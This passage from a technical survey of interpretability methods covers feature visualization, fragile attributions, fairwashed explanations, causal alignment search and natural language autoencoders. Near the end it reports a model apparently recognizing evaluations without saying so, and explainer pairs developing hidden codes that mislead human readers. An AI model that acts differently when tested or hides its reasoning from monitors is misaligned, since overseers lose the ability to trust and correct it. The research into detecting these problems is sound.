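But the search gave an incomplete picture even of this neuron. Many unrelated texts also activated it at levels up to 5, and it responded mainly to examples only above that level. The highest activation found varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs with different starting texts. Even the texts that most strongly activated a neuron in layer 3 had no clear theme.

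Thompson and colleagues compared the search with a scan of 100 million tokens of existing text, using 50 random directions in each of seven layers. The search found higher values when there was no limit on fluency, but the scan did slightly better when they considered only reasonably fluent results. Optimization is therefore most useful for finding unusual inputs, or when researchers want to study only a few neurons, since a single scan can cover thousands.

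### Do the pictures help people?

For images, too, the obvious alternative to feature visualization is to look at the photographs that activate a neuron most. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature map in Inception V1 and nine with the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs activated the feature map more.

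The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images from the 2017 method, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs, they were right 92% of the time and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The difference was larger in a second experiment with 23 participants, who were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople, and visualizations that researchers had picked for clarity were not significantly more helpful than randomly chosen ones.

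The design may have favored photographs, since participants used them to make predictions about other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of the method is to explain how networks respond to natural images. However, supporters of synthetic images argue that these can separate features that usually appear together in photographs. Photographs of dogs almost always show both eyes and faces, so researchers can't tell from them which of the two activates a neuron. An optimized image could show the eye alone.

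Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. In one copy the patch reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. They asked 323 crowdsourced participants to choose the copy with the higher activation.

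Participants without any reference images were right 60% of the time. Synthetic images raised this to about 67%, and photographs helped just as much. Combining the two didn't help more, and neither did blurring everything in the photographs except the most important area. A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the main object remains more visible, was right 63% of the time without any information about the unit. The study's two first authors also took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdsourced participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

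The synthetic images therefore gave participants no measurable advantage in identifying what causes an activation. However, a patch of fixed size is a crude intervention, and a difference may be hard to detect when most answers are only slightly better than guesses. Both studies also used the 2017 method on a single network, so they don't show whether newer methods such as MACO would do better.

### What a maximum leaves out

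In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined whether a network processes visualizations the same way as photographs. They optimized an image for each class of Inception V1 and compared its activations in every layer with those for photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. In the first two thirds of the network, the similarity was close to 0, so the visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of airplanes as to photographs of cats. The similarity rose only in the last third.

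They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. This claim is stronger than their measurements support. The visualizations helped people predict responses to photographs in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, so they must contain some relevant information. But the result does show that optimized images often reach a high activation through different intermediate steps than natural images do, so they are poor evidence about those steps.

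Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose visualizations show arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while the networks' behavior on photographs stays almost the same. In one case, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This is possible because the search moves through images very different from photographs, and the network can behave differently on those images.

A theorem in the same paper shows that better optimization can't remove this uncertainty. It assumes a perfect search that finds the images with the highest and lowest activation, along with the two activation values. Someone must then predict the activation for another image from this information alone. Guessing the midpoint between the two values gives an error of at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of reading the visualizations can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee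 correctly identifying whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees are possible only with strong prior knowledge, for example that the activation changes very slowly from image to image.

Two networks can have the same perfect visualization but rely on different features, even if both compute linear functions. Suppose b measures how much a bird looks like a waterbird and h measures how much the background looks like water, both from 0 to 1. One network computes 0.9b + 0.1h, relying mostly on the bird, and another computes 0.1b + 0.9h, relying mostly on the background. Both have their minimum of 0 at b = h = 0 and their maximum of 1 at b = h = 1, so a perfect visualization would show a waterbird over water for both. But for a waterbird on land, the first network's score is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

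The theorem concerns the worst case. For every network, there is another with the same extremes that would mislead the reader, but this doesn't mean training often produces such networks. The error bound also counts the single worst input, even if it is an image nobody would use. The theorem doesn't cover additional evidence, such as moderately activating examples or experiments with edited images. Geirhos and colleagues consider feature visualization useful for exploring hypotheses, but advise against using it to confirm them and recommend combining it with other methods.

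### Small changes that alter the explanation

Unlike feature visualization, which moves far from ordinary images, the second kind of search starts with an ordinary image and looks for a nearly identical one with a very different explanation. If such an image exists, a doctor who uses a heat map to decide where to take a biopsy might choose a different place because of a change to the image that no one can see.

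Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested this on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small classifier, SqueezeNet, had labeled correctly. They explained its predictions with the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to relevance propagation. An optimized change of at most 8 in each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, moved the highlighted areas to other parts of the image, while the predicted class stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to disturb.

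Even random changes of the same size left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. This figure makes the maps seem less stable than they look, since the overall shape of the highlighted area stayed largely the same. Random noise mainly changed the ranking of individual pixels, whereas optimized changes could move the highlighted area to a different object.

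The effect extends beyond heat maps to influence functions, which estimate which training examples most affected a prediction. When Ghorbani and colleagues applied optimized changes of the same size to pictures of roses and sunflowers, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

Their explanation of this fragility starts from the second derivatives. A small change δ to the input changes the gradient by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. If the score is g(w·x), a weighted sum followed by a smooth nonlinear function, then every entry of the gradient changes by the fraction

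(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

Suppose w has length 1 and its d weights are equal in size. If δ shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight, then w·δ is ε√d. With 150,528 inputs, this is about 388ε, while random shifts of the same size typically give only about ε. As in the noise-like visualizations, many tiny changes add up because each one increases w·δ.

This simple model explains only part of the effect, because all entries of its gradient change by the same fraction. The heat map becomes stronger or weaker but keeps its pattern. The pattern can change only if the network has several hidden units and the shift alters their relative contributions. In such a network, the direction that changes the explanation most can differ from the one that changes the prediction most. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the two directions were often close to perpendicular in a network trained on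 small photographs, which is why an explanation can change while the prediction stays the same.

Ghorbani and colleagues don't regard the attribution methods as broken. The input gradient is correct both before and after the perturbation, because the network's sensitivities differ at the two points. It is a mistake to assume that the gradient at one input also describes the inputs near it.

### Curvature and smoothing

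A network that outputs the larger of two inputs shows how an explanation can change when the output does not. It can compute max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (0.51, 0.49), the output is 0.51 and the input gradient is (1, 0). At (0.49, 0.51), the output is still 0.51, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each input by 0.02 moves the entire attribution from one input to the other.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe this geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, or a curve if the input has only two dimensions, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface keeps the output constant but can turn the gradient, and the curvature is the rate at which it turns. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, so a step of 0.1 along it turns the gradient by about 57 degrees if r is 0.1, but by less than one degree if r is 10.

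For networks with softplus in place of ReLU, they prove a limit on this effect. Let n be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let p and p₀ be two nearby inputs with the same output. Then

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

Here λ is the strongest curvature in the area, d is the distance between the inputs along the surface, β is the sharpness of the softplus function, and C depends on the network's weights. The gradient must be nonzero everywhere in the area. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound goes to infinity. This is consistent with the example, where the gradient turns by 90 degrees at a single point, the sharp corner.

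The distance along the surface can be much longer than the straight line between the two inputs, so the bound can allow a large change even for images that look identical. The bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that a large change exists. C involves products of the sizes of the layers' weights, so it may be too large for the bound to guarantee much for a deep network. The bound is useful in practice because it depends on β, which an analyst can reduce.

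The experiments show that large changes in the heat maps are possible. For each of six attribution methods, Dombrowski and colleagues took 100 pairs of ImageNet images and slightly altered one image in each pair to make its heat map resemble the other's. The resulting heat maps were close to their targets, including those of relevance propagation, which the theorem doesn't cover. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals, and every predicted class stayed the same. The main tests used VGG-16, and three other architectures gave comparable results.

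To fix this, they compute the explanation on a copy of the network that uses softplus with a small β, while the original network still makes the predictions. In the example with β = 1, the gradient is about (0.505, 0.495) at the first point and (0.495, 0.505) at the second, so the jump almost disappears. On the manipulated photographs, lowering β brought back heat maps similar to the original ones. Optimizing directly against the smoothed explanation was still possible but much less effective. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but took much more computation.

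Smoothing also changes what the explanation describes. At (0.51, 0.49), only the first input affects the original network's output, but the smoothed explanation gives both inputs almost equal weight. This is a reasonable summary of the area around the point, where either input can be larger. But the smoothed copy is a different function, with an output of about 1.19 instead of 0.51. A smaller β makes an explanation more stable but less specific to the network and the input.

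### Directions without data

Curvature explains how the gradient can change between nearby inputs, but training also leaves much of the gradient undetermined at each input. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, so they occupy a thin, curved region of the space of possible images, called a manifold. Because training evaluates the network only on this manifold, the labels constrain how the output changes along it, but not how the output changes in directions that leave it.

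*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the data vary in d directions and each input has D numbers, then for any classifier there is another with the same output on all the data but almost any desired gradient explanation. After suitable scaling, the average squared difference from the desired explanation is at most d/D. For small color images with 3,072 numbers that vary in 50 directions, this bound is less than 0.02. The proof assumes that the data lie exactly on a d-dimensional manifold, which is an idealization for real photographs.

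A simple example is a model for bank loans that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The input also includes taxes, which are always 40% of income. Because income and taxes always move together, their weights can change in ways that cancel out for every real applicant. A model can therefore make the same decisions, based mainly on gender, while its attributions suggest that it relies mainly on income and taxes.

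Anders and colleagues also trained image classifiers to show that this freedom exists in practice. The networks' heat maps closely resembled the number 42 whatever the image showed, while accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. A single network produced this result for the input gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, so comparing these methods would not have revealed the problem.

Projecting the gradient onto the manifold fixes this by keeping only the part that points along directions in which the data vary. Two models with the same output on the manifold must have the same projected gradient. In the loan example, both models have projected weights of about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, so the reliance on gender is visible again.

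With real data, the directions have to be estimated. For two data sets of small grayscale images, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbors. The images in CIFAR-10, a data set of small color photographs, were too far apart for this method, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Training took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe estimating the directions as computationally demanding and challenging for large data sets such as ImageNet. The projected explanations were less noisy and much harder to manipulate, even when the optimization targeted them directly.

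Projection works in the loan example because gender and income vary independently among the applicants. It fails when the features always vary together in the data. In the toy example where every waterbird is over water and every landbird is over land, the bird-only and background-only networks have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Projecting either gradient onto the line b = h gives (0.5, 0.5). The projected explanation is stable, but it no longer shows which network will fail when a waterbird stands on land.

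## Fitting the explanation by gradient descent

Gradient descent can also adjust the explanation while the network and its inputs stay fixed. The explanation then has parameters φ of its own, such as the weights of a probe, and the search minimizes

mismatch(Eᵩ, network) + λ · size(Eᵩ)

The first term measures how poorly the explanation accounts for the network's behavior, and the second keeps the explanation small enough to read. The search tries far more candidates than a person could by hand, so it can find both structure that people miss and explanations that fit for the wrong reasons.

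### Learned masks

Occlusion hides one part of the input at a time, so it overlooks parts that can stand in for each other. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, learn a mask for the whole image at once. Each pixel i gets a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it, for example with a blurred version. The search minimizes

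f(masked image) + λ · Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ)

where f is the class score. It therefore looks for the smallest deletion that lowers the score.

For a network with the score 2 · ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂) and the input (1, 1), the masked score is 2m₁ + 6m₂ if deleted inputs are replaced with zero. The derivatives of the objective are 2 − λ for m₁ and 6 − λ for m₂. With λ = 4, gradient descent raises m₁ to 1 and lowers m₂ to 0, so the mask deletes only the second input. It would delete both inputs with λ = 1 and neither with λ = 7.

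If the score is min(1, x₁ + x₂), either input is enough on its own, so occlusion assigns zero to both. Deleting both lowers the score from 1 to 0 and adds a penalty of 2λ, so the best mask deletes both when λ is below 0.5. Gradient descent reaches this mask from (0.4, 0.4) but not from the full mask, where the score is flat, so the result can depend on the starting point.

If every pixel in the mask can vary freely, optimization can also produce a fine pattern that disrupts the network without covering anything meaningful. To discourage this, Fong and Vedaldi learn a coarse mask, penalize differences between neighboring values, and randomly shift the image during optimization. Researchers use similar methods in feature visualization.

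The same idea works inside a network. A transformer consists of attention heads and small feed-forward networks called MLP layers, and each passes its output to many later components. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) learn a mask over these connections, or edges. Where the mask is 0, the receiving component gets the signal from a different prompt, such as the same sentence with other names. They optimize the mask to keep the model's predictions the same with as few original edges as possible. Mask values can take any value between 0 and 1 during training, but are pushed toward 0 or 1. The remaining edges form a circuit, a proposed account of which parts of the model do the task.

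On standard tasks with GPT-2, the resulting circuits had less than half as many edges as those from earlier methods but matched the model equally well. In CodeLlama-13B, the method removed more than 99.96% of the edges while keeping the full model's performance. But a circuit that is sufficient for a task need not be the only one, because the mask may leave out backup components.

### Estimating an intervention from a gradient

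Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an activation with its value from another input. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one component's activation from the first prompt to the second changes the second answer to "Paris", that component probably helps recall the location.

Testing every component this way takes one run of the model for each. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda popularized in 2023, estimates all the effects at once from a first-order approximation:

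change in output ≈ (a_source − a_base) · ∂f/∂a

Here a_base is the activation in the base run, which receives the patch, and a_source is the activation that replaces it. The gradient comes from the base run. The estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

The linear estimate fails when the output curves between the two activations. Suppose the output is the logistic function of a single activation, which a patch lowers from 6 to −6. The slope at 6 is about 0.0025, so the estimated change is −0.03, but the actual change is −0.995. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) shows that this kind of saturation in attention can cause components to be missed. When attention is almost entirely on one token, its gradient is close to zero, although a real patch could move the attention elsewhere. *AtP\** fixes this by recomputing the attention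 weights exactly.

A second failure they describe occurs when a component has two large effects that nearly cancel. If the true effects are +1 and −0.9, an error of 10% in the first doubles the estimated total or reduces it to zero. Researchers can limit both problems by using the estimate to select candidates and then testing these with actual patches, although they won't test a component that the estimate misses.

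### Distributed alignment search

Patching a whole component is too coarse if the relevant information lies along a direction that mixes many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions. The hypothesis is a small program with intermediate variables, and DAS searches the network for a place where each variable could be stored.

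In their simplest example, the program computes "P and Q". It stores P in one variable and Q in another, and its output is true if both are true. The network has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂,  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Its output is true if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four combinations of 0 and 1.

We can test whether h₁ stores the first variable by using (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source. If the program takes its first variable from the source, its output changes from false to true. In the network, the same swap changes h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60. The sum becomes 1.54, which still gives an output of false, so h₁ alone does not store the first variable.

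But these two neurons are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again produces the activations for (1, 1), which sum to 1.88, and the output becomes true, as the program predicts.

DAS learns this rotation by gradient descent. For many pairs of inputs, it swaps the first coordinates of the rotated activations and penalizes the difference between the network's output and the program's. The network and the program stay frozen. Many pairs are necessary because each one rules out only some rotations. The pair above is consistent with any direction between about 14 and 51 degrees. For a second pair, with base (1, 1) and source (1, 0), the swap should leave the output unchanged, which rules out directions above about 23 degrees.

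The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same output. A perfect score means the two are causally aligned in the sense used in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025).

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network trained to output true if two pairs of objects both match or neither does. The proposed program first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. In the first layer, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00 and a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, with chance at 0.50. These accuracies were measured on the data used to fit the rotation.

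A second experiment shows that even a perfect score can support the wrong description. BERT, a language model, had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word. DAS found a subspace (a set of directions) that seemed to encode whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal", again with an accuracy of 1.00. But a second search could divide this subspace almost perfectly into two parts, each encoding the identity of one word. The model had stored the two words separately, and the relation between them was only implicit.

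Learning a full rotation takes a lot of computation for large models. *RAVEL* (2024) describes a version that learns only the few directions it will swap. Researchers normally choose the number of directions in advance, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it with a mask over the rotated coordinates. The mask's values start between 0 and 1 and gradually approach either 0 or 1.

### Directions that work only when patched

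DAS optimizes a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the output correctly, but the network might not use that direction in normal operation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a network that copies its input x to its output. The network's three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third unit carries x to the output. The first also contains x but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always zero.

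Suppose we swap activations along the direction halfway between the first two units, with x = 1 as the base and x = 3 as the source. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 3. This is what would happen if the direction stored x. The difference between the inputs comes from the first unit, and the patch transfers it to the second unit, which is normally inactive.

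They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to", where the correct next word is "Mary". DAS searched for a direction that encodes which name comes first. They scored each patch by the percentage reduction in the model's preference for the correct name.

| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| Entire MLP layer | −8% |
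| Direction found by DAS in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Direction found by DAS in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

The MLP layer has 3,072 hidden activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on its output. If the learned direction carries the signal, removing the part of it that lies among these should make no difference. Removing that part eliminated most of the effect for the MLP layer but hardly changed it for the residual stream, the running sum to which every component adds its output. Makelov and colleagues therefore regard the residual-stream direction as a success of the same method, and other evidence about the model's circuit supports this view.

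Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

The toy network illustrates the first objection. At x = 1, the part of (1, 0, 1) along the supposedly illusory direction is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which contributes 1 to the output. The remaining part, (0.5, −0.5, 1), contributes −1 + 1 = 0, so the illusory direction accounts for the whole output in these coordinates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, but reply that a similar change of coordinates in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components.

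Their case is stronger in GPT-2 because patching the entire MLP layer didn't reduce the preference at all. If one direction in that layer encodes the position of the names, other directions must normally cancel its effect. Either way, it would be wrong to conclude that this layer determines which name the model chooses. Patching the whole component is therefore a useful check on any direction found inside it.

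### How flexible an explainer can be

Gradient descent could learn much more flexible maps than rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the rotation with an arbitrary reversible function and proved that this allows any network that solves a task to be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can produce every output, and that the network is large enough to match the algorithm's steps.

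The reason is that activations that differ for every input also identify the input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore work like a lookup table: it identifies the two inputs in a swap and returns an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The map can thus implement the algorithm even if the network doesn't.

Sutter and colleagues learned such maps in practice. On the task with two names, their maps reached 100% accuracy on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, even when the models had random weights. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the maps could still align them with an algorithm that solves it. On a small random network built to compare pairs of objects, the maps reached more than 80% accuracy.

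Random networks are therefore a useful control. With linear maps, Geiger and colleagues found no structure in small random networks, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. An accuracy of 90% on a trained network is weak evidence of structure if the same search reaches 85% on a random one, though the trained network may still have that structure.

Tests on new inputs can miss a map's failures if those inputs are too similar to the training data. The maps for the language models did well on new sentences containing names seen in training, but failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs.

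The third control limits the explainer's capacity, for example by allowing only linear maps. During the training of the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly along with the model's own performance, whereas an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout. This makes the linear result look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't justify this intuition formally. A linear map would also miss information that some networks store nonlinearly, and even a nonlinear map can miss a real variable if it has too little capacity. The accuracy of their nonlinear map stayed near 50% for one algorithm, although further experiments suggested that the network did encode the variable.

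Researchers faced the same trade-off with probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) assign random labels to words and measure how well a probe learns them. A probe that does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real property has enough capacity to memorize its answers.

### When a reader sees only the explanation

Another way to fit explanations is to train two models together. The explainer takes the whole input and outputs a small part or a short description of it. The reader receives only this explanation and is trained to predict the label or the output of the model under study. If the reader predicts accurately, the explanation must contain enough information for the prediction.

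*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) uses this design. One network selects words from a text, such as a beer review, and a second predicts the rating from those words alone. Penalties favor short selections of neighboring words, so that the result reads like an excerpt. Word selection is not differentiable, so the selector is trained with a score-function estimator. L2X, from *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018), explains an existing model in a similar way. It selects a fixed number of input features that best predict that model's output, and is trained using the Gumbel-softmax relaxation.

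This design is weak because the choice of what to show also carries information. Suppose an image has four pixels, each bright or dark with equal probability. The label is "same" if the first two pixels match and "different" otherwise. The explainer can show the reader only one pixel. Each pixel's brightness is independent of the label, so a reader who knows only that brightness can guess the label correctly no more than 50% of the time on average.

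But the explainer receives the whole image, so it can select the third pixel whenever the label is "same" and the fourth whenever it is "different". The reader can then predict the label correctly every time from the pixel's position, ignoring its brightness. The mask points to parts of the image that have nothing to do with the label, because the explainer has already computed the label and encoded it in the choice of pixel.

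Joint training can reach this solution by accident. If the explainer happens to select the third pixel for 60% of the "same" images and the fourth for 60% of the others, a reader can get 60% accuracy from the position alone. Once the reader relies on position, the explainer gets a better score for selecting more consistently, and that consistency strengthens the reader's reliance on position.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that popular methods that train the explainer and reader jointly can encode predictions in this way. To prevent this, they train the reader on randomly selected parts of the input, so that the selection carries no information about the label during training. In the example, such a reader would be right 50% of the time with the one-pixel mask and 100% with the first two pixels. They use this independent reader both to evaluate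 explanations (EVAL-X) and to train a new explainer (REAL-X). However, the reader must make predictions from a huge number of possible selections, so a low score may be due to a poor reader as well as a poor explanation.

Concept bottleneck models restrict the explanation to concepts people named in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced them in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. In their bird classifier, one network predicts attributes such as wing color from a photograph, and another predicts which of 200 species the bird belongs to from these attributes alone. A user can correct a wrong attribute and see how the species prediction changes.

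This design can also hide information in the explanation. Suppose two species both have yellow beaks, and the only concept is "yellow beak". The correct answer is the same for both, but the concept network outputs a probability, which could be 0.90 for one species and 0.99 for the other. A person would read both as "yes", while the second network can separate the species with a threshold at 0.95. The average loss on the concept rises from almost 0 to 0.058, and the loss on the species can fall from 0.69 to almost 0. This lowers the total loss unless the concept loss has at least about 12 times the weight of the species loss. A smaller gap between the probabilities would add even less to the concept loss.

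Koh and colleagues' results are consistent with such leakage. Training both networks together gave an error of about 20% on bird species. Training the concept network first, freezing it, and then training the second network on its outputs gave an error of about 24%. The improvement from joint training came from letting the species labels change the concept predictions, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it was leakage.

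In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) show that learned concepts encode additional information and that natural countermeasures don't fully remove it. Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 would stop the yellow-beak trick, but with many concepts a model could still use the pattern of yes-or-no answers as a code. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) attribute the incentive to leak to concept sets that lack information the task needs and to concept predictors that treat each concept separately. They add a separate channel for the missing information and model how the concepts depend on each other. This keeps the named concepts accurate, but the prediction then relies partly on an unnamed channel.

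### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic applied joint training to explanations in ordinary English in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained two modified copies of the language model under study and kept the original fixed. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to reproduce the activation from the description alone.

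They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always returns the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, because its output is a vector with a usable gradient. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning, because sampled words pass back no useful gradient. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with a lower reconstruction error than the rest of the group more likely.

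This objective doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some runs produced garbled text while their FVE kept rising. Training therefore starts with summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be attending to at the end of a text. Training on these summaries alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty for moving too far from the initial writing style.

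As training progressed, the descriptions became more informative on tests where the researchers knew what the activation should contain, though some gains were small. On one classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. The descriptions also helped in actual investigations. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and its descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This clue led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

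Some evidence comes from changing the model's activations. At the end of the first line of a rhyme, the description indicated a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to a mouse, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then switched to the mouse rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that such experiments show a causal connection, but point out that the added vector carries the content of the edit. The model may respond to that vector as it would to an instruction. In that case, the switch would not prove that the original description was right about a belief or plan.

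Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. On ordinary coding transcripts the rate was 4%, from two conversations about designing evaluations. In another test, automated investigators had to discover why a model had been trained to misbehave. Those with access to the descriptions could succeed without seeing the training data. They did so in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for the baselines, according to a summary by the website Noqta.

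#### Hidden codes

As with the one-pixel mask, the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training, so the wording and order carried little hidden information. But these tests would miss a code in which the name of one king stands for another, because a faithful paraphrase keeps every claim, including false ones.

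In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of this second kind in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of each text was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction depended on false statements. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True statements still affected it, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

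*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule out such codes. If the verbalizer wrote "dog" for every cat and "cat" for every dog, and the reconstructor reversed the swap, the score would stay the same but a human reader would be misled. In tests of two released autoencoders, substituting another reconstructor revealed a private convention in the autoencoder for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

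#### Invented detail

False claims are a problem even without a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizers often invented details of the text, at roughly the same rate throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. For example, a description might correctly identify a text as Korean history but name a source that the text never mentions. Claims that recurred at neighboring words were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

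Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims from a released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing each with a false alternative. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because the same kind of test often missed a topic that the activation was known to contain. But the result shows how an autoencoder can score well by getting the gist of a text right while inventing the details.

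Denamganaï tested how far a reader can rely on the descriptions by having a language model judge use them to pick the true account of a conversation from close but false alternatives. On a scale from 0% for uninformative evidence to 100% for a perfect ranking, the judge scored 12% with the descriptions for Qwen and about 25% with those for Gemma, compared with 92 to 100% with the conversation itself. The descriptions worked much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, which is closer to what their training rewards.

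Reading the conversation is easier in such cases, so the descriptions are most valuable when they reveal something that isn't in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the common objection that the verbalizer merely reconstructs nearby text, using models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Verbalizers trained on the original models named the word at 14 to 27% of positions. They could not have copied it from the text, but they might have guessed it from the hints. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B usually identified an author's age or native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

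Results are weaker for the causes of a model's behavior. Denamganaï tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. A linear probe could find this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing saw no improvement on a similar test after the first 100 training steps and suggest that the activations may contain little information of this kind. The probe's success makes that less likely for the two models Denamganaï studied. Their descriptions seem to lose information that the activations contain.

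Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make the descriptions less useful even as the reconstruction improves. Scores for identifying the historical period of a book and for naming a method used in a math problem rose at first and then declined. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help the reconstructor gradually replace details that help a person. Adding a reward for true claims, as judged by another language model, made the descriptions more accurate when the reward was used only for the last 50 steps. When it was used throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which left fewer false claims to penalize.

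## Training a model to rely on the right things

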